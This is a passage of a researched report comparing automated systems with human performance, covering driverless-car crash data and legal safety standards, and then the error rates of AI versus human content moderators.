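One way to include companies that keep their mileage secret is to compare the kinds of crashes they have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this with 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving automated vehicles from every company that reported to NHTSA. The paper lists one author and no institution or funder. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes, based on the companies' descriptions, into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Most of the main results concern cars without a driver on board.

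Jang found two differences regardless of which crashes were counted as serious. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes, at 23% to 46% of their share among human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, at 19% to 56% of the human figure. In serious rear-end collisions, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while the two are equally common for human drivers. This pattern also held when the dominant company was excluded, although the interval then ran from 0 to 45 times per 100.

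The mix of crash types does not show how often a car crashes. If one fleet has 10 crashes while turning and 90 others, and a second has 20 and 180 over the same distance, both have the same mix but the second crashes twice as often. Jang's findings therefore support the Waymo studies only indirectly. The software also categorised only 74% of the crashes it could be tested on correctly. It recognised just 7 of the 26 cases in which the automated car struck the other vehicle, apparently because it followed the company's framing of events. Jang instead based the rear-end result on the coded fields in the official reports.

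Jang also measured how much empty cars affect the injury figures. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes but 28% of the driverless ones. When Jang left out empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues had noticed the same problem. In their police-reportable crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty.

Empty cars have no passengers to injure when they crash, which is a real benefit, but driving around empty also adds traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Suppose Waymo has 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have over the same distance, but drives two miles for every mile a passenger travels. If the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, Waymo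 has 36 injury crashes for every 100 they would have had, so the reduction falls from 82% to 64%. It falls less if they would have taken taxis, since taxis also drive around empty.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, because people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people make these claims against the vehicle's insurer, so the claims come closer to measuring responsibility than a count of all crashes does. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries.

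The study compared Waymo with two human baselines, which were all drivers in the same areas and drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars often have automatic braking and other safety equipment, so the second baseline helps separate the effect of better driving from the effect of a better car. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than all drivers and 86% fewer than drivers of the newer cars. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%.

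Drivers of newer cars make noticeably fewer claims than drivers in general, even though the two percentages are close. For every 100 property-damage claims that all drivers make over some distance, Waymo makes 12. That is 86% below the figure for newer cars, so drivers of those cars make about 86. This is 14 fewer than drivers in general, and Waymo makes another 74 fewer. For injury claims, the figures are 100 for all drivers, 80 for drivers of newer cars and 8 for Waymo. A one-fifth reduction in injury claims with newer cars is sizeable, though people who buy new cars may also drive differently.

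Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction compared with all drivers, estimated at 92%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. An earlier study by the same partners covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims, which Waymo described as "completely eliminated."

### An attentive driver as the baseline

The average human record includes people who drive drunk, half asleep or while reading messages. It is the right comparison for judging what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, because those people are on the road. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average human record does not make a car "safe", and that it is also legitimate to ask how well a person could drive. But Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state highway safety officials (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less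 often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

Waymo uses a stricter baseline in some of its tests, a simulated driver who is sober, well rested and always looking at the danger. It calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes crash simulations that compared this driver with Waymo's software. No crash rate exists for such a driver on real roads, because people are attentive only some of the time and nobody records how many miles they drive in that state.

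In the model, the driver's reaction time depends on how suddenly the danger develops. To set it, Waymo's researchers studied recordings of real crashes and near misses and marked when each situation began to depart from what a driver would expect and when the need to act had become clear. People reacted quickly when the change was sudden and more slowly when the danger built up gradually. The model reproduces this pattern, then simulates the driver braking or swerving as an attentive person would.

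In 2022 Waymo reported results for 16 simulated situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, either a model of an attentive human driver or Waymo's own software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and the software avoided 12. By Waymo's estimate, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. Attention alone would therefore have prevented most of these crashes, and the software avoided only two more than an attentive driver would have. That advantage is much less impressive than the software's advantage over the average driver, and 16 cases are too few to establish it firmly. Waymo also built the driver model and ran the simulations itself.

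This baseline entered public debate in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run into the road from behind a tall vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo estimated from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A collision at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6.

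But the comparison begins when the child appears, with both drivers already travelling at 17 miles per hour. It tests how fast each reacts but leaves out whether they should have slowed down beforehand. A careful person who sees a school and parked vehicles that could hide a child may slow down before one appears. Small differences in speed would have mattered a good deal here. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would stop a car travelling at 15 within the same distance.

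NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own. Waymo's claim about braking can be correct even if investigators conclude that the car was going too fast for the street. The next section covers the separate question of whether the law should measure a driverless car against an average, attentive or careful driver.

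### Other automated drivers

We can learn little about automated driving in general from findings about Waymo. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, free software that many university researchers use, in a simulated town at the University of Michigan. It estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average human driver's rate of 3.00 per million miles.

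Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that a plain simulation would need enormous mileage to measure them. Liu and colleagues therefore made the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than in reality, then corrected for this statistically. In a separate check against real crash records, their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the true rate. In another set of tests, Autoware passed 6 of 14 basic driving tasks. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit someone in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

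Autoware is a research tool and no company offers the public rides with the version tested, so its rate doesn't measure the safety of the cars that people can hire. It does show that software can drive a car by itself and still be far worse at it than a person. The record of Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, is another reason not to generalise from Waymo. In the San Francisco comparison with ride-hail drivers, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

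Tesla's published comparisons describe people driving with AI assistance, rather than driverless cars. Its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when necessary. For years, Tesla has reported how many miles its cars travel per crash with the software on, and compared this with a much lower figure for the average American driver.

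Critics found several of the mismatches described above in these reports. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, while the national average covered all roads. In its reports up to 2025, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, but took the national figure from police-reported crashes, which include many milder ones. Its cars were also newer than average. All three differences make Tesla's record look better. The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of the company's early figures for road type and found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

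Drivers can also switch such a system off when conditions become difficult, so people drive the hardest miles. Tesla counts a crash against the software if the driver switched it off in the five seconds before impact, which removes one easy way to hide failures. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on a closed track, where it passed both tasks they set, one with another vehicle and one with a pedestrian or cyclist. They meant the test to demonstrate their method, and two tasks cannot establish a crash rate.

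### What the record can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for us to estimate their rate well from a short driving record. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet with that rate would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

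Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison. Its count of about three crashes with serious injuries includes any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes should be between zero and three, unless some of the crashes marked as unknown were fatal. Zero fatal crashes would be good evidence of a lower death rate, but if there were three, the true rate could be anywhere from 90% below the human rate to 46% above it.

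The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Waymo's cars do not drive drunk or send text messages, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit, which removes several leading causes of road deaths. In another set of simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because these simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make. If such mistakes are rare, detecting them will take many more miles on real roads.

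## How good a driver should the law require a driverless car to be?

Lawmakers who want driverless cars to be as safe as human drivers have to decide which human drivers they mean. Before Britain legislated, the Law Commissions, which advise its governments on legal reform, asked the public whether a driverless car should have to be safer overall than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* consultation (2026), everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

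### What each standard would permit

The average-driver standard is the easiest to meet. The average includes drunk drivers, so Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, describes a car that only matches it as "somewhere between drunk and sober". According to *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the average also includes cars over 20 years old with little safety equipment. A new driverless car could therefore meet the standard partly because of its brakes and airbags.

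Official statistics give no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so Goodall estimated how their rate compares with the average, using an American study that recorded over 3,500 drivers with cameras and sensors for 30 million miles. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7% of the driving sampled but in only 12.3% of the crashes, so their crash rate in that state was about two-thirds of the average (0.123 / 0.187). Nearly all of the improvement came from paying attention. Leaving out drunk driving alone lowered the rate by less than 1%. However, these figures include many minor bumps, and alcohol contributes much more to fatal crashes.

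GAMAB, a European railway rule whose name abbreviates the French for "overall at least as good", allows a new transport system only if its total risk is no higher than that of a comparable existing one. On the roads, its strictness depends on what counts as the existing system. If that is ordinary traffic, GAMAB is close to the average-driver standard. If it is a driverless taxi service that already operates safely, every later company has to be at least as safe as that service.

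Others want driverless cars to be many times safer than people. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over all the conditions in which a car may drive. It also says the car must be no worse than human drivers in any one set of conditions, so that a company cannot use a good average to hide dangerous driving in heavy rain, for example.

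Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and assume that Goodall's estimate for all crashes also holds for injuries. The standards would then set these limits:

| Standard | Injury crashes allowed |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fewer than 100 |
| Careful and competent driver | About 67 |
| GAMAB, compared with ordinary traffic | 100 |
| GAMAB, compared with Waymo's service | 18 |
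| Ten times safer | 10 |

A car with 90 injury crashes would pass only where the comparison is with average drivers or ordinary traffic. Waymo's cars, with 18, would meet every standard except the last. Their reduction in serious injuries, which Waymo puts at 95%, would meet that one too.

### The law in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

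A car can meet one aim without meeting the other. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver would improve road safety if it replaced average drivers, but it would still be less safe than a careful driver. A car as good as a careful driver could still cause more crashes than average drivers would have had on the same trips if it drove nearly half its miles empty, as Waymo's cars do in California.

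This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026, when the government published a draft of the principles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before the transport secretary can authorise any car under the Act. BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

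The draft sets the standard at that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The UK government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that adopting one would go beyond international rules and delay the benefits of the technology. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions. British fleets are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates, and the figures would be available only after the decision to authorise a car.

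Regulators would instead judge how a car behaves, including how it controls its speed and direction, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law, treats other road users and adapts to conditions. Under the draft, companies that compare a car with people should use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

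The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible, but a driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume that someone who stops for one cyclist will recognise the next. Software can pass the same test and still fail in a situation that no person would find confusing. The Act therefore also requires the government to monitor the cars on the road and report on their safety every year.

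### The United Nations rules and the United States

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules require automated cars to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of their safety management and report on how the cars perform after release.

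The rules contain no single number that a car has to reach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that a manufacturer must make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a "general concept" and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. One company could simulate a reference driver and another could list how a good driver behaves, and the text favours neither method. Two cars could therefore meet the same legal standard after being compared with quite different drivers.

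The forum adopted the rules under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that countries in the 1958 treaty will accept one another's approvals, and that the rules are expected to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 treaty that has no such mutual recognition. Countries in that treaty may then write the rules into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The American vote therefore did not by itself create a legal standard for American roads.

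American law has mostly regulated the vehicle and left open how well its software must drive. When Goodall reviewed the law in 2021, neither federal nor state rules banned a driverless car for exceeding a set crash rate. The federal regulator, NHTSA, could order a company to fix a defect that posed an "unreasonable risk", which had no numerical threshold. California required permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's in October 2023 after judging the company's cars unsafe, and did not have to show that they were worse than any particular kind of human driver.

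Federal law makes one explicit comparison, in its exemptions for manufacturers whose designs break existing vehicle standards, for example by leaving out the steering wheel. According to a 2017 RAND paper, one ground for an exemption is a new safety feature that protects people at least as well as the existing standard does. At the time, each exemption covered at most 2,500 cars a year. This safety test resembles GAMAB, but it compares one piece of equipment with another and leaves out the skill of the driver.

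### The cost of waiting for better cars

Any standard stricter than the average human driver may keep out driverless cars that would have saved lives. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, estimates how many lives, and it became the main source for the argument that driverless cars should be allowed early. It compares a policy that admits cars 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

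In simplified form, their model calculates the deaths in each year as:

deaths = *M* × [(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *v*]

Here *M* is the total number of miles driven, *a* is the share driven by automated cars, and *h* and *v* are the deaths per mile with human and automated drivers. The model then compares total deaths with those in a future without automated cars. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) stress that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, so the user has to supply both.

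RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario.

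The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If companies could make them nearly perfect with small fleets, a strict standard would delay them only briefly, and the delay would lead to few deaths. Kalra and Groves acknowledged this possibility but considered it implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that it was more plausible than they thought. Its cars became much safer than human drivers while covering, in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year. CTV News, citing the International Energy Agency, puts the number of driverless taxis in China and the United States at about 8,000 in 2025, far below the mass sales of the early scenario. However, Waymo operates only in selected cities, so its results don't show that a company could make its cars as safe everywhere without a much larger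 fleet. They also don't show that Waymo's competitors could match its safety at all.

When a much safer service is available, a new driverless car's effect on safety also depends on how its passengers would otherwise have traveled. A car with 90 injury crashes for every 100 that average drivers have makes the roads safer if its passengers would otherwise have driven. If they would otherwise have taken a Waymo, which has 18, the new car has five times as many injury crashes. Kalra and Groves' calculation holds only for passengers who would otherwise have driven.

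It would also be very hard to know that a car was 10% safer. Goodall uses a 2018 US rate of 1.13 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's total, before a 10% reduction in deaths could be clearly distinguished from chance. The most permissive standard is therefore the hardest to verify before release, and a regulator who relied on it might approve cars that drove worse than people.

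Kalra herself thought the right bar was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the report.

### When fewer deaths overall means more for some

The safety engineer Philip Koopman and other critics object that harm can shift from one group to another even when the average improves. Suppose 100 people a year die in crashes in a region where only people drive, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. After driverless cars replace human drivers, 35 die in vehicles and 25 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 40%, which makes the cars safer than both the average driver and Goodall's careful one, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 25%.

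GAMAB would permit this too, because it applies only to the overall risk. A tenfold reduction would leave at most 10 deaths in all, so pedestrians could not be worse off than before, but a smaller group could. If 2 of the original 100 deaths were of wheelchair users, that number could double to 4 within the limit. The extra condition in *Ten Times Safer* would not necessarily prevent this, because it compares driving conditions, not groups of people.

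The obvious reply is that keeping these cars off the road would prevent 5 deaths on foot but lead to 45 more in vehicles. Most people are also passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so allowing the cars would probably lower their total risk. This is less persuasive for children, who walk near traffic and cannot choose to drive, or for anyone too poor to use the new cars. The objection also doesn't require a ban, because a regulator could make the company improve how its cars detect pedestrians or keep them off the streets where the extra deaths occur.

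A good average safety record can also excuse careless driving in a particular place. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses Koopman's criticism of the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, which is about whether the car should have slowed down beforehand. A court would not excuse a human driver for failing to slow down just because they had driven a million miles without a crash, and Koopman wants the same standard to apply to software.

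The British draft addresses the worry about groups by stating that driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It does not define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether the 25% rise in the example would be acceptable in return for 40 fewer deaths. The longest driving record so far shows no sign of such a transfer of risk. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, as well as fewer with cyclists. The UK government cites the pedestrian figure, but it comes from one company and does not separate children from adults.

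### How safe people want the cars to be

In surveys, people want driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of the 873 respondents would accept a car that was 10% safer, the level in the RAND scenario. Another 872 people answered a matching question about a human taxi driver.

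Most people in both groups also rated their own driving highly. The median respondent believed 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they drove more safely than a given level were much less willing to accept a driverless car at that level, and this predicted their answers better than age or sex. The scale did not let people rate themselves worse than average, so a second survey asked 896 people to rank themselves among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and those who rated themselves higher again demanded safer driverless cars.

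A third study casts doubt on the idea that people demand so much of driverless cars because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Those participants lowered their own rating by 12 percentile points and became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on driverless cars barely changed. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human taxi driver.

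Goodall's review of earlier surveys found a similar double standard. In Tianjin, China, half of respondents would accept a death rate for automated cars only if it was 86% lower than the rate they would accept for human drivers. In an American survey, most participants wanted a driverless car to rank between the 95th and 99th percentile of drivers. Goodall points out that this standard may be impossible to meet, since many people never crash, and a car that had to match the safest 1% might not be allowed a single crash.

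These are answers to hypothetical questions, and most date from before people could easily hail a driverless taxi. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real passengers may behave differently, and mention anecdotes of nervous riders who relaxed soon after getting in.

More recent British research examined public views of the legal standard itself. In six workshops that the government commissioned, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam instead. A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that requiring cars to be safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. The British draft allows companies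 to exceed the "careful and competent" standard but does not require them to.

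## Does automated content moderation make worse mistakes than human moderators?

A content moderator can err by removing a post that the rules allow or by leaving up one that they forbid. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. A platform that deletes anything suspicious will miss few threats but will also delete many harmless jokes. Researchers therefore measure both precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator caught.

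Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its automated moderation in 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who said that January that scanning automatically for every violation had caused "too many mistakes". According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook acted on only 3.4 million hateful posts in its next report, the fewest since 2018. Meta reported far fewer wrongful removals, but violent content and harassment increased. Whether moderation improved depends on how much worse it is to leave up a harmful post than to remove a harmless one.

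### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Unlike a car crash, a moderation mistake can only be identified by interpreting a rule, and people interpret rules differently. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to sort 540,000 tweets from September 2022 into hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neutral, using Twitter's own policy. Three people judged each tweet. Their agreement was 0.50 overall, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

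Suppose someone who was insulted with a slur quotes the insult in a post to complain about it. An ordinary user may report the post because of the slur, and a contract moderator with half a minute to decide may remove it for the same reason. A policy specialist would know whether the platform lets people quote abuse to condemn it. Members of the group the slur targets may see at once that the post is a complaint, and may also recognise coded insults that the specialist would let through.

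Whether an AI system or a human moderator makes more mistakes can depend on who judges the posts. Suppose the two agree on 90 of 100 posts, and on the other 10 the moderator removes the post while the AI system leaves it up. If specialists consider 8 of those 10 acceptable, the moderator was wrong on 8 and the AI system on 2. If the people targeted by the posts consider 7 of them hateful, the moderator was wrong on 3 and the AI system on 7.

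A test that treats ordinary users' judgments as the correct answers can miss a bias those users share with the machine. Cinoo Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that both human users and automated systems disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism. Such a test would have counted many of the systems' wrong flags as correct.

A platform's own estimate of harmful content can change when it retrains its human reviewers. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of content seen on Instagram that was banned nudity or sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, without any known change in what people posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

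### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposes GPT-4 as a moderator. Policy experts first label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts examine the disagreements, rewrite whatever was unclear in the policy and repeat the process until they are satisfied. The method therefore uses the experts' reading of the policy as the standard.

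OpenAI compared GPT-4's labels with those of lightly trained and well-trained moderators. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that the model was about as good as the lightly trained group, while the well-trained group did better in every area tested, though often by a small margin. The result is only weak evidence about how GPT-4 would have performed on a real platform, because the post did not say how many people or examples the comparison involved, and OpenAI sells access to the model.

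The right baseline depends on which of the two groups a platform's moderators resemble. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* describes a talk by Dave Willner, whose help OpenAI acknowledged in its post. Willner considered outsourced moderators ineffective because they are typically badly paid, poorly trained and traumatised by what they see. If he is right, moderators in much of the industry were closer to the lightly trained group, and GPT-4 would have matched them.

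Other early research treated moderators' decisions as the correct answers. *Watch Your Language* (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, apply the rules of communities on the discussion site Reddit. In the median community, the model agreed with the human moderators on 64% of comments, and they had removed 83% of the comments it marked for removal. Because this design counts every moderator decision as correct, it measures how well the model matched the moderators and cannot show that the model was worse than they were.

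### Newer models and professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The models and reviewers had to identify videos that some advertisers avoid because they show drugs, alcohol or tobacco, involve death or war, or are meant for children. All four researchers work for Zefr, a company that does this kind of screening. The table converts the paper's precision and recall figures into approximate numbers of mistakes.

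| | Risky videos missed, of 823 | Safe videos flagged, of 677 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 25 | 13 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (Google) | 19 | 154 | $56 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 143 | 47 | $419 |

The two models made similar numbers of mistakes, 173 and 190, but of opposite kinds. Gemini missed about as few risky videos as the human reviewers did, at about one-seventeenth of the cost, but it wrongly flagged roughly twelve times as many safe ones. An advertiser who mainly fears appearing beside a war video might accept that, but a video maker who depends on advertising would not.

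The human score is probably too high, because a senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and may have been inclined to accept them. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

More recent models still miss harmful content and flag harmless content. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as moderators, found that OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content, while the older Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. A single accuracy figure does not show either problem.

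Forbidden posts are also much rarer on a real platform than in most tests. Over half of the videos in Levi and colleagues' study were risky, whereas Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 2,900 in a million. A model that caught all 2,900 but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would remove about 20,000 acceptable tweets, or about seven for every hateful one.

Tonneau and colleagues tested the most popular free classifiers, a commercial one and GPT-5.1 (an OpenAI model from late 2025). None combined high precision with high recall in any of the eight languages tested. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate speech, but only by also flagging a great deal that was not hateful. The classifiers' most common serious error was to mistake swearing and general abuse for attacks on a protected group.

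The study concludes that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. This holds if the alternative is three trained people who can vote and then discuss hard cases, because the study used their labels as the correct answers. It does not show how often one hurried moderator would have misjudged the same tweets. That error rate could be high too, given how often the trained people disagreed.

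### What platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It doesn't require the same for human moderators, so a platform can comply without revealing which makes more mistakes. Platforms must also report how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. But many people never complain, and reversals are a particularly poor measure of how many forbidden posts stay up.

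Meta publishes a precision figure for its own enforcement. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals that quarter was a mistake, and these mistakes affected fewer than one in every thousand posts. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts as over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together about 570,000 a day. By mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

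The rise in Meta's precision while it was giving more work to AI is weak evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes, because the figure covers automated systems and human reviewers together (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). To measure precision, people label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. A platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases and leaving more forbidden posts up.

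In March 2026, Meta announced that it planned to rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on language models. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, AI caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also mentions two baselines. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but the condition for using a system is that it consistently beats the "current methods". A system could therefore be worse than the best reviewers and still replace the ordinary ones.

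Meta shifted quickly to AI moderation. By June, it said that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a target of over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Other platforms have also shifted towards AI moderation. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs as part of this change.

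In November 2026, several Meta employees told the Guardian that the result of using AI for moderation was "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their complaints in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that AI often removes acceptable posts, struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and leaves users with fewer staff who can correct a mistake. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. It did not say which humans it compared them with, or who decided what was a mistake. Both sides could be right, since average performance across all content can improve while decisions on difficult cases in smaller languages get worse.

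*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the civil society network APC, similarly warns that weaker safety teams will hurt people in unstable countries most. It also acknowledges that the old system was chronically understaffed and depended on underpaid workers.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, has been more welcoming of LLM moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less psychological harm to reviewers. It also warns about bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and notes that the Board has asked for independent oversight and performance data. Although the Board has confidential access to Meta's system, it is still asking the public how such systems compare with older software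 and human reviewers.

European regulators have so far enforced transparency rules. Tonneau and colleagues note that the European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) for breaching them. An inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open.

### Error rates and total harm

AI and human moderators with the same error rate may do different amounts of harm. If human moderators make 1 million decisions and 2% are wrong, they make 20,000 mistakes. An AI system that makes 50 million decisions with the same error rate makes 1 million mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), one Meta employee raised the concern that automated systems' mistakes can happen at greater scale because the systems work faster than people.

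A lower error rate may not offset an increase in the number of decisions. If Meta's 13% is a reduction in mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes still rises once the AI system makes more than about 15% more decisions than people did.

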